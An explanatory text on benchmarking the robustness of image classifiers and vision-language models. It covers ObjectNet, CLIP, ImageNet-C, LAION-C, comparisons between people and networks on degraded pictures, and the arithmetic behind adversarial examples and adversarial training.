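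The researchers paid online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. A program randomly chose one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations of the object. The worker's phone showed an animated box turning into the required position, and the worker lined up the object with the box's outline. Workers saw a short description of the object but no example picture, so that they would not all look for the same kind of teapot. Nearly 6,000 workers sent in 95,824 pictures. The researchers threw out about half, many because the worker had photographed a picture on a screen, and kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object.

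Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, across the 113 categories the two share. Later networks did better on both, but the gap stayed about the same. The researchers had recorded the conditions of each photograph, so they could measure how much each condition affected accuracy. For ResNet-152, a widely used network, accuracy varied by about 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between the best and worst rotations, and 15 between the best and worst camera angles. When the researchers kept only the favourable settings, accuracy came most of the way back to the usual level.

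Extra training on ObjectNet helped less than similar training on other image collections. The team retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the new pictures, which they forbid other users of the set to do. The model's accuracy on the shared categories rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per category, and to 50% with 64. On 11 other collections, eight pictures per category had typically added about 37 points.

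People seem to find ObjectNet fairly easy. In a preliminary test, seven people scored around 95%, but they had to say which objects were present in a scene. The networks had to guess the one object that the label named, and a bedroom photograph labelled "hammer" may also show a lamp, a pillow and a book. Because the tasks differed, subtracting the networks' score from the human score exaggerates the gap between them.

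Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, made a similar objection, arguing that the networks had learned from pictures dominated by one object, and that finding the right object in a crowded room is a separate task from recognising it. He drew a box around the target in all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and gave the networks only what was inside. This raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points over the published scores. When he ran the networks himself, they scored lower on the full pictures than the published results, and using only the boxed area added 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

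Borji calculated that even if cropping added 25 points to the best published scores, the networks would remain well below their ImageNet level. He also thought that many of the pictures were hard for people. Clutter probably caused a good part of the 40 to 45 point drop in accuracy on ObjectNet, and unusual positions and surroundings probably caused much of the rest.

### Effective robustness

A smaller fall does not by itself make one classifier more robust than another. Classifiers with higher scores on the old pictures also tend to have higher scores on the new ones, so a tester has to separate a real gain in robustness from a general gain in accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to do this, which they call effective robustness. The tester takes a group of ordinary classifiers and fits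 a line that predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. Effective robustness is how far a classifier *f* lies above that line:

$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

Here *β* is the prediction from the line.

The following numbers are invented. Four ordinary classifiers score 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on the old pictures and 46%, 57%, 68% and 79% on the new ones. These pairs of scores all lie on the line *β*(*x*) = 1.1*x* − 20, where *x* is the score on the old pictures. A fifth classifier, trained by a new method, scores 80% on the old pictures and 74% on the new ones. The line predicts 1.1 × 80 − 20 = 68%, so the fifth classifier's effective robustness is 74 − 68 = 6 points.

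The ordinary classifier with 90% on the old pictures has an effective robustness of zero, but it gets 79% of the new pictures right, five points more than the fifth classifier. It is the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers on pictures like the new ones. If developers had made the fifth classifier by modifying the ordinary one, they would have narrowed the gap between its old and new scores by making it worse on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on the new pictures that a modification causes. In this invented case, it is −5 points. A useful method should have positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

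They fit the line after converting each accuracy *a*, written as a fraction, to ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)), because a straight line through raw percentages could predict scores above 100%. They tested 204 classifiers. The line accounted for nearly all the differences among ordinary classifiers on ImageNetV2 and 95% of them on ObjectNet. Most methods designed to improve robustness left classifiers on or near the line. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of images, but even the best cases gained only about 1 to 2 points, and one network trained on 300 million images ended up slightly below the line.

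Person D and FixRes had nearly the same accuracy on the original ImageNet pictures, 95.7% and 95.5%, but D was 5.2 points more accurate on the new ones in ImageNetV2. So in 2020 people were several points more robust than the best model, even though it had trained on a billion extra pictures.

### Models trained on pictures from the web

That changed in 2021 with OpenAI's CLIP models, which Radford and colleagues trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). CLIP learns to match pictures with their text. To use it as a classifier, a tester writes a short phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a kettle", and takes the phrase that CLIP matches most closely to the picture. This is called zero-shot use because the model needs no labelled examples from the benchmark.

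The team tested CLIP on seven shifted sets, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, a collection of sketches and frames from videos. All the zero-shot models scored well above the line for ordinary classifiers. The gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets shrank by up to 75%, so a fall of 40 points would become, at best, a fall of 10. The improvement was smallest on ImageNetV2. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) compared CLIP models with corresponding standard ones and found that the CLIP models were more accurate on every natural shift it tested except ImageNetV2.

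Much of the advantage disappeared when Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's internal features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had taken the field about three years, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose on ImageNetV2, whose pictures are closest to ImageNet's, and fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet. A supplier who tunes a model to win on one benchmark may therefore make it less robust. However, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that models from the open-source collection OpenCLIP kept a significant part of their robustness after further training on ImageNet.

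CLIP differed from earlier classifiers both in learning from text and in the pictures it learned from. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) separated these two differences by training CLIP-style models on ImageNet pictures with captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, and much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP models. Learning from text was therefore not enough, and CLIP's advantage must come largely from the pictures it was trained on.

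Researchers disagree about why those pictures help. One possibility is that a model trained on varied pictures learns what a banana looks like in general, so it can recognise bananas in kinds of picture that were not in its training data. Another is that the 400 million web pictures already include sketches, odd camera angles and cluttered bedrooms. The shifted sets differ from ImageNet, but they may differ much less from CLIP's training data, in which case a good score on them would be little evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar input.

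Exact copies of test pictures in the training data are not the main explanation. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of pictures from 35 test collections. The typical overlap was 2.2%, and the largest detectable gain in accuracy from it was 0.6 points. ObjectNet had no overlap, because its pictures were newer than the training data. The search could have missed some copies, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) points out that outsiders can't repeat it, since OpenAI has not released the data. Even a perfect search for copies would not settle whether the training data included similar pictures, such as a different photograph of a similar hammer on a similar bed.

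CLIP's poor result on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most people can read easily, supports the view that resemblance to the training data matters. CLIP scored only 88%, less than a very simple statistical method working directly on the pixels. When the researchers searched CLIP's training data, they found almost no pictures that looked like MNIST digits. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve the underlying problem of poor generalisation, and that its developers had mostly tried to make the training data so varied that few inputs would be unfamiliar.

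A model's failure on one unusual collection does not prove that its good scores elsewhere come from training on similar pictures. A more direct test is to remove from the web data everything that looks like the test pictures, retrain the model and measure how much of its lead remains. If most of it remains, the model has learned something more general. Similarity to the training data could also explain good scores on blurred and noisy pictures, which are common on the web, and those of speech recognisers such as Whisper, which learned from online recordings.

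If a model scores well mainly because the test images resemble its training images, it should do well on household objects, which people photograph constantly, but may do badly on a factory's own machine parts or on scans from a rare instrument. A high score on ObjectNet would then give a buyer only weak evidence that the model will work on the factory's parts.

Scores on these sets had risen a good deal by the time the ObjectNet team studied viewing times. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy*, an article about that work, reports that models do well on current test sets, including those designed to remove the usual biases, but that people still do better in real applications. The figures comparing people and machines on ImageNetV2 are from 2020, so a fall of 5 to 8 points should not be quoted as the gap for a model released in 2026. Showing that such a model matches people would require a new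 comparison.

Old test sets are also becoming less suitable for this purpose. ObjectNet was newer than CLIP's training data, but it has been public since 2019, and later collections of web pictures may include it. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that developers can find and remove copies. A buyer can avoid the problem by photographing a few hundred objects where the system will be used, after its training has ended, and having several people label the photographs without seeing the system's answers.

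## Testing with noise, blur, shifts and rotations

A photograph of a kettle on a bathroom floor differs from the usual ImageNet photograph in several ways at once, so a tester can't tell from a wrong answer which difference caused it. A tester who blurs a picture that the classifier already labels correctly knows what has changed. This method is also quick, because a program can alter thousands of pictures in an afternoon and the old labels usually still apply.

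### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich built the best-known test of this kind, ImageNet-C, from the ImageNet pictures meant for developers' own checks. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions:

- three kinds of noise
- four kinds of blur, from a lens out of focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera rushing towards the object
- snow, frost, fog and a change in brightness
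- a change in contrast, local stretching, coarse pixels and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes in five strengths, from barely visible to almost destroying the picture, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. The programs also add some variation, so no two pictures get the same fog.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because a network trained on all 15 might do well on them without handling a sixteenth any better. They supply four other corruptions for tuning, including mud spattered on the lens.

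Some corruptions are much harder than others. Fog often hides an object that a change in brightness leaves in plain view. To put them on a common scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the top-1 error rate of classifier *f* on corruption *c* at strength *s*, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

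Suppose a classifier's error rates at the five strengths of fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 59, 69, 79, 89 and 99%. The classifier's corruption error for fog is the sum of its rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 250/395, or 63%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, and is 100% for AlexNet by definition.

The 63% means that the classifier in the example makes 63 mistakes for every 100 AlexNet makes. It is easy to confuse with the classifier's error rate on the foggy pictures, which is 50%. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) avoids this confusion by giving the plain average error beside the ratio. It also notes that researchers have used slightly different software to produce the corrupted pictures, so a buyer comparing two suppliers' scores should check that both used the same files.

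ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, clearly better than AlexNet. But it also had a much lower error rate on clean pictures, 23.9% against 43.5%, and a classifier that makes fewer errors on clean pictures will usually make fewer on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative corruption error, subtracting the clean error rate at each strength before dividing. If the classifier in the fog example gets 20% of clean pictures wrong and AlexNet gets 44% wrong, fog adds 150 points to the first total and 175 to the second, and the relative figure is 86%. ResNet-50's relative figure, averaged over the 15 corruptions, was 105%. Corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than it reduced AlexNet's, so nearly all of its advantage came from being better on clean pictures. Some larger designs did improve on this measure too, such as ResNeXt-101, which reached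 80.1%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from these results that "superhuman" classifiers were "decidedly subhuman". They may well have been right, but ImageNet-C scores networks relative to AlexNet, so the scores don't show how networks compare with people. That comparison requires testing people on degraded pictures as well.

### People and networks on the same degraded pictures

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared people and neural networks on distorted pictures in a laboratory. They grouped ImageNet pictures into 16 everyday categories, such as bird, oven and truck, so that participants didn't need to know dog breeds. Each participant saw a picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. For the networks, the researchers added up the ImageNet category scores within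 each everyday category and took the highest total as the answer. Over 12 experiments, most with five or six people, they collected 82,880 human answers.

The three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) did about as well as people on greyscale pictures and on pictures with swapped colours. People did slightly better at low contrast and in two experiments that altered the mix of coarse and fine detail. They did much better on pictures with noise, blur or any of three kinds of local warping, pictures reduced to their fine detail, and pictures turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The human scores underestimate what people can do, because the researchers kept the viewing time short to match a network's single pass.

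ResNet-152 labelled almost every strongly noisy picture "bottle", whereas people's answers stayed spread over the 16 categories even when the pictures became very hard.

Next, the team trained new ResNet-50 networks on degraded pictures, one network per degradation. Each beat people by a wide margin on the degradation it had trained on, so the networks' design did not prevent them from recognising objects in noise. But this skill did not carry over to other degradations. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance on uniform noise, which makes each pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. Even a network trained on eight conditions scored only 11 to 14% on the one noise left out, compared with 6.25% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

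The two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Geirhos and colleagues tested people only on uniform noise and relied on informal comparison for the other kind, so the evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about machines. People did cope with uniform noise, and with warping that they are very unlikely to have seen before. A system that a supplier says "handles noise" may handle only the kind in its training pictures, so buyers should ask which degradations the developers trained it on.

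In 2021, the same group made the comparison again with newer models, in the study where Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues warned against assuming people are near-perfect on difficult pictures. Much of the accuracy gap had closed. The best models, which had trained on far more pictures than ImageNet contains, beat people on most of the degraded test sets, though people still saw each picture only briefly.

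As with CLIP, these good scores might come from more general features or from blurred and noisy photographs in the training data. A tester needs degradations that the training photographs don't contain to find out which.

### Distortions that are rare on the web

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of whether models trained on web pictures can handle corruptions that are new to them. Many recent models were trained on LAION, a family of public collections of captioned web pictures. When the researchers searched it for the ImageNet-C corruptions by name, they easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. Because such pictures are in the training data, a good score on ImageNet-C no longer shows that a model trained on LAION can handle something new.

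LAION-C consists of 131,040 test pictures, made by applying six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday categories. To check that these distortions were less familiar than ImageNet-C's, the researchers measured how much each set's pictures differed from LAION's in the features that a CLIP model computes. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models also scored lower on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence of unfamiliarity because a test can be hard for other reasons.

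A test can also be hard because the distortion has removed the information needed to recognise the object. The researchers ruled this out for most of their pictures by training one large model on 336,000 distorted examples. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures redrawn as vertical lines. So the distorted pictures still contained a good deal of information about the objects, though not necessarily information that people could use.

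The team tested 58 vision models, and also tested the general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on part of the set. Nineteen students provided the human scores. Each student viewed 600 pictures, which gave 11,400 answers in all. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on a category. Students received a small bonus for doing well. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five distortion strengths. EVA-02 is a large model that did well on all six distortions.

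| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-02 | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic (tiles replaced by other pictures of similar colour) | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Glitched (strips shifted sideways, colours offset) | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines (picture redrawn in short line segments) | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes (hundreds of shapes on top) | 34.3 | 40.4 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
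| Stickers (hundreds of small picture patches on top) | 29.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard (squares made lighter or darker) | 53.1 | 63.4 | 93.6 | 98.6 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 66.8 | 67.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best human observers, even on distortions that were almost certainly absent from their training data. They call this a paradigm shift because people were far ahead only a few years earlier.

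### How much the LAION-C result supports

The table compares the best person with the best model, but the model was chosen from a much larger group. Each student appears to have seen only two of the six distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so the best person is the best of about six. But a score on 300 pictures has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, and picking the highest of six such scores favours people who were lucky. Luck hardly affects the models' scores, because they classified over 20,000 pictures per distortion. For the first three distortions in the table, the best person and the best model are less than five points apart, and neither has a secure lead. On the other three, the best model leads by 18 to 41 points, far too much for luck to explain.

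A buyer installs one model, so a single model's scores are more useful than the best score on each distortion. EVA-02 beat the average person on all six distortions and the best person on four. A related model, EVA-G, had the highest overall score, 67.5%, but scored slightly below the average person on the mosaic and glitched pictures. The best person's 55.2% is an average of different students' top scores, so a single model beat the combined best of several people by 12 points. This makes the overall result stronger than "best against best" suggests.

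That lead depends on which distortions the researchers chose. On the mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures, EVA-02 averages 63.3% and the best people average 64.0%, so a benchmark made only from these three distortions would have shown almost no difference. On the other three, EVA-02 averages 70.2% and the best people average 46.5%.

Stickers and shapes, two of the distortions on which the models lead, hide over 60% of the object at the weakest setting and over 90% at the strongest. The EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help with covered objects. If so, objects covered by stickers are more familiar to these models than their rarity on the web implies.

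A recogniser can also get the right answer from the background. When stickers cover a boat, the water still visible between them narrows the 16 possible categories to a few. Li and colleagues think the models probably use background pixels, but they did not test this directly. A tester could do so by covering the object completely. Accuracy well above the 6.25% expected from guessing would then show that the background alone was enough. Relying on the background helps a recogniser sort holiday photographs, but it would cause errors in a boatyard, where the boats stand on trailers.

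The viewing conditions probably lowered people's scores. They had 2.5 seconds per picture, over ten times as long as in the earlier experiments and enough to move their eyes around it, but less than a careful person would take over a puzzling mosaic. A chin rest kept their heads at a fixed distance, so they couldn't step back, which can make a mosaic easier to make out. It helped them that the categories, such as snake and chair, were easy to tell apart, and seeing 300 pictures with the same distortion gave them a chance to get used to it. Nobody has measured the net effect.

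The result answers the objection that large models cope with bad pictures only because they have seen the same defects before. On 16 everyday categories and with limited viewing time, a few leading models coped with strange distortions about as well as capable students, and much better when something covered the object or changed its lighting. But people still beat every model tested at the strongest vertical-line setting, so the models were not better in all bad conditions. People and models also made quite different mistakes.

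### Small shifts, rotations and unusual poses

Moving an object within a picture can cause classification errors even if the picture stays sharp. No experiment on people is needed to know that a person who recognises a kettle will still recognise it one pixel further to the left, so a classifier that changes its answer clearly differs from a person.

Hendrycks and Dietterich measured such changes with a second benchmark, ImageNet-P. It consists of short sequences, each made from one photograph, in which the picture slides sideways by a pixel at a time, turns, tilts, or changes slightly in size. There are also sequences with noise, blur, snow and brightness. For *m* sequences of *n* frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's top answer changes:

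$$FP=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big]$$

The formula does not use the correct labels, so it counts even a change from one wrong answer to another. A classifier that gave the same wrong answer throughout would get a perfect score, so the measure is only useful alongside accuracy.

When the picture changed slightly in size from frame to frame, ResNet-18, a small network, changed its answer at 15.6% of steps, or between four and five times on average in a 31-frame sequence showing one object. Networks that coped better with noise and blur were not always steadier. The VGG networks did worse than ResNets on ImageNet-C but about as well, or better, on these sequences, so testing with noise does not replace testing with shifts.

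Azulay and Weiss, in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), examined the effect of moving an object by a single pixel and traced the problem to subsampling. Most convolutional networks shrink the grid of filter responses several times, often by keeping only every second value. The values that remain depend on exactly where a detail falls, so the network's answer can change when the object moves, even though the network applies the same small filters at every position.

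The table shows an invented row of six responses, with one strong response of 8. The network keeps the first, third and fifth values.

| | Responses | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 8, 0 |
| Shifted by one | 0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Shifted by two | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 0 | 0, 0, 8 |
| Original position, smoothed first | 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Shifted by one, smoothed first | 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 0, 2, 2 |

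A shift of one place makes the strong response vanish, while a shift of two only moves it. A network that halves its grid five times is guaranteed to produce the same pattern in a new position only if the shift is a multiple of 32 pixels. Signal engineers usually address this by smoothing the values before discarding any. In the last two rows, smoothing spreads each response to its neighbours, and the kept values add up to 4 in both positions. The pattern still changes a little, but the response no longer vanishes.

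Another common remedy is to train the network on shifted copies of the pictures. Azulay and Weiss argued that this helps mainly with pictures that resemble the training set. If photographers nearly always put the object in the middle, the network learns to tolerate small movements around the middle but may still fail when the object is near an edge.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2019) tested each picture under many combinations of modest rotation and shift, and counted it as correct only if the classifier got every combination right. Accuracy fell steeply. It fell much less when each picture was given one random rotation and shift. A crooked camera is like the random case, so the smaller drop is the one to expect in ordinary use.

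Rotating a photograph turns the background along with the object, whereas rotating the object itself reveals sides that photographs seldom show. Alcorn and colleagues (2019), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects, such as a school bus, from many directions. Networks that recognised an object in its usual pose misclassified it in most others, which agrees with the ObjectNet results for rotated objects. People can find unusual views difficult too, so a fair comparison for large rotations requires showing people and networks the same rotated images. In tests that did this, such as that of Geirhos and colleagues, people did much better than the networks.

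### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many current systems are vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 of them in *VLM-RobustBench*, all openly available and with at most 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). The test has 49 kinds of change, of which 42 come in three strengths and seven, such as mirroring the image, are either applied or not, making 133 settings. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which cover university subjects and require more reasoning. The main averages cover nine models and exclude the two that reason at length before answering, which the paper reports separately.

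For a typical model, 65 to 90% of the mild changes lowered the MMBench score by at most one percentage point. However, the mildest setting of glass blur lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while the strongest darkening, which left a tenth of the brightness, lowered them by only 1.6. A breakdown in the same paper shows that the Qwen family of models lost about 4 points from that darkening, still less than the 7 they lost from mild glass blur. Strong JPEG compression, which is easy to see, lowered most models' scores by less than one point. The largest losses came from resampling, which recalculates the picture on a finer or coarser grid of pixels, and from warping. At the strongest settings, resampling lowered scores by 26 to 34 points, depending on the model, and warping by 23 to 29.

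Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models process a picture. Most divide it into small squares and compute features for each. Darkening or compressing a picture leaves the arrangement of details within a square intact, while warping and resampling disturb it. Saxena and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

No people took part in the study, which limits what it shows about the gap between people and machines. "Mild" and "strong" refer to program settings, and nobody measured how hard the pictures are to see. For the Qwen models, the loss from glass blur fell from 7.0 points to 5.6 and then 4.1 as the setting rose. Glass blur usually shuffles neighbouring pixels as well as smoothing them, and the setting here controls the smoothing. A low setting may therefore leave the shuffled pixels more visible and make the picture harder for people too. The resampling figure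 also needs caution, because the paper lists the operation as upsampling by a factor of six, and enlarging a picture does not normally remove detail. A tester should look at the resulting pictures before attributing the loss to the models.

Some changes may also have altered the right answer. Turning the picture upside down lowered MMBench scores by 10.3 points, reversing its colours by 10.1 and mirroring it by 6.9, but the researchers kept the same questions and accepted answers. If a question asks which side of the table the cup is on, mirroring the picture makes the accepted answer wrong, so a model that reads the picture correctly loses the point. Reversing the colours causes the same problem for questions about colour.

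The study's comparisons among changes and among models are more useful. They show that how a change looks is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's score, and that families of models have different weaknesses. The strongest setting of one type of noise lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' by 5.1. Showing that the models are more fragile than people would require testing people on the same questions and altered pictures. The study also tested fairly small open models, so its results may not apply to the largest commercial ones.

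Saxena and colleagues also measured how well each model answered without the picture, and others testing such systems should do the same. Pictures raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where models often answered from the text alone. A model that barely uses the picture cannot lose much accuracy when the picture gets worse, and its small loss might be mistaken for robustness. To correct for this, they divide the loss by the gain from having the picture. Molmo2-8B scored 88.4% on MMBench with pictures and 40.0% without, a gain of 48.4 points. The worst resampling setting lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70% of that gain.

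### Choosing the changes and reading the scores

Testers should start with the changes that are likely to occur in the intended use. For a camera outside a warehouse, these include darkness, rain on the lens, motion blur and a mount that has slipped by a few degrees. The tests should also cover resizing and compression, because the software between the camera and the model may do either to every picture. Testers should add one or two distortions that the developers are unlikely to have trained on, since the 2018 experiments showed that success on one kind of noise may not extend to another. Someone should then check a sample of the altered pictures to see whether their labels are still correct.

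Testers should choose distortion strengths according to how well people do. If a change is so slight that everyone scores 99%, or so severe that everyone guesses, the test cannot distinguish people from machines. Li and colleagues therefore chose their five strengths so that performance ranged from nearly perfect to chance. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), an earlier paper by Geirhos's group, instead measures how strong a distortion people and machines can each take before their accuracy falls to 50%. Suppose that people score 60% at noise level 0.4 and 40% at level 0.6. Drawing a straight line between these points gives a 50% level of 0.5. A network that reaches 50% at 0.2 tolerates less than half as much noise, and the tester can print pictures at the two noise levels side by side for a buyer to judge. Using the same physical scale for people and machines avoids the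 trouble with labels such as "mild".

An overall average gives every type of change equal weight unless the tester chooses different weights. ImageNet-C counts snow as much as JPEG compression, though an indoor system constantly processes JPEG-compressed images and never encounters snow. A buyer who knows roughly how often each corruption will occur in use can weight the scores accordingly.

Even a well-weighted average can hide a large failure. Molmo2-8B's accuracy on MMBench fell by an average of about two points over the 133 settings, and over 90% of the mild changes lowered it by no more than one point. The worst setting lowered it by 33.9 points, but this adds only a quarter of a point to the average because it is one setting among 133. Saxena and colleagues therefore report the worst single loss and the share of settings that lower a model's accuracy by more than a tenth of its normal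 value. For Molmo2-8B that share is 4.5%, or six settings.

An average can also hide errors within a single setting, because some answers change from wrong to right. When the researchers turned the pictures upside down, 12.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 2.0% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by only 10.4 percentage points.

A buyer should therefore ask for a separate result for each type of change, with human scores for comparison, and look first at the system's worst result. Poor accuracy in heavy snow may not matter in an office, but if the system does worst on resized pictures and the buyer's own software resizes every picture, it will always perform at that level.

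## Testing with changes chosen to cause errors

When testers add noise or blur, they pick the change without knowing which one would do the most harm. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had a computer search for the harmful ones. They took a picture *x* that a network labelled correctly, chose a wrong category *l*, and looked for the smallest change *r* that would make the network answer *l*:

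$$\min_{r}\ \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps each of the picture's *m* values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The exact minimum is hard to compute, but an approximate search succeeded for every picture the team tried, on every network. In one set of examples, AlexNet classified every altered photograph as an ostrich. The typical change to a value was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps between black and white in an ordinary picture file.

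Random changes did much less damage than changes computed to cause errors. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, computed changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the network's accuracy was still 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues found that many of the pictures altered to fool one network also fooled others, including some trained on entirely different pictures. This contradicted what they considered a natural expectation, that the harmful pattern would be an accident of one network's training. Changes computed for one small digit-recognising network caused a second one to misread 20.3% of the digits, while slightly stronger random noise caused it no errors.

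### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Take a classifier that multiplies each input *x<sub>i</sub>* by a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, adds up the results and answers "kettle" if the total is positive and "teapot" if it is negative. Suppose that an attacker may change each input by at most *e*. The most harmful choice is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. All the small effects then point the same way, and the score falls by

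$$e\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| \;=\; e\,m\,n$$

where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* the average size of a weight.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Suppose every weight is 0.001 or −0.001, and *e* is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary picture file can record. Changing one input by *e* moves the score by about four millionths, but changing every input by *e* so that all the changes push the score the same way moves it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255, or about 0.59. That is enough to change the label of a picture with a score of 0.4 from kettle to teapot.

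Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 1/255. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is

$$e\,m\sqrt{n}\;=\;\tfrac{1}{255}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\;\approx\;0.0015$$

This is 388 times smaller. A tester could try a million random patterns without getting close to a shift of 0.59. Even random changes as large as the whole range from black to white would typically shift the score by only 0.39, and they would make the picture unrecognisable. A classifier can therefore pass every test with ordinary noise and still fail in the worst case.

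The calculation is exact for a simple linear classifier. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. The rate rose to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, though people can still read such digits easily. A neural network has no single list of weights like a linear classifier's, but a program can calculate how steeply the network's error rises with each pixel of a given picture and use those slopes instead. Changes of 0.25 based on the slopes made one network misread 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

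Researchers still disagree about how far the linear explanation accounts for the weakness of large networks. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a picture and its altered version lay on different pieces, and that the harmful direction crossed more bends than a random one. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation's basic assumption. The result refutes a strict version of the assumption, but the arithmetic still works approximately if the slopes change little between the two pictures.

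*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) supports this looser version by proving that one step along the gradient flips the answer of certain networks with random weights. These networks are untrained, so the weakness can arise without a fault in the training data. Theorists are still studying the question for other designs, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Ilyas and colleagues (2019) instead argue that trained networks rely on features that predict the label but are easily disturbed by small changes.

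### Robust accuracy and how to train for it

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system labels correctly under every possible change within a stated limit. Suppose a system labels 94 of 100 pictures correctly, but 20 of those 94 can be changed within the limit so that it labels them wrongly. Its ordinary accuracy is 94% and its robust accuracy is 74%. The robust figure cannot be interpreted without the limit, which is usually the largest change allowed to any one pixel value, such as 8/255.

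Developers can train a network for robust accuracy directly. If *L* is the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is badly wrong, they look for the network settings *θ* that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le b} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

For each training picture, the program searches for the change *δ* within the limit *b* that most increases the network's error. It then adjusts the network to do better on the altered picture and repeats the search, because the adjusted network is vulnerable to different changes.

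When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit network on a mixture of ordinary and altered digits, its error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. This is expected from the arithmetic, because random noise almost never points in the harmful direction and so gives the network few harmful examples to learn from.

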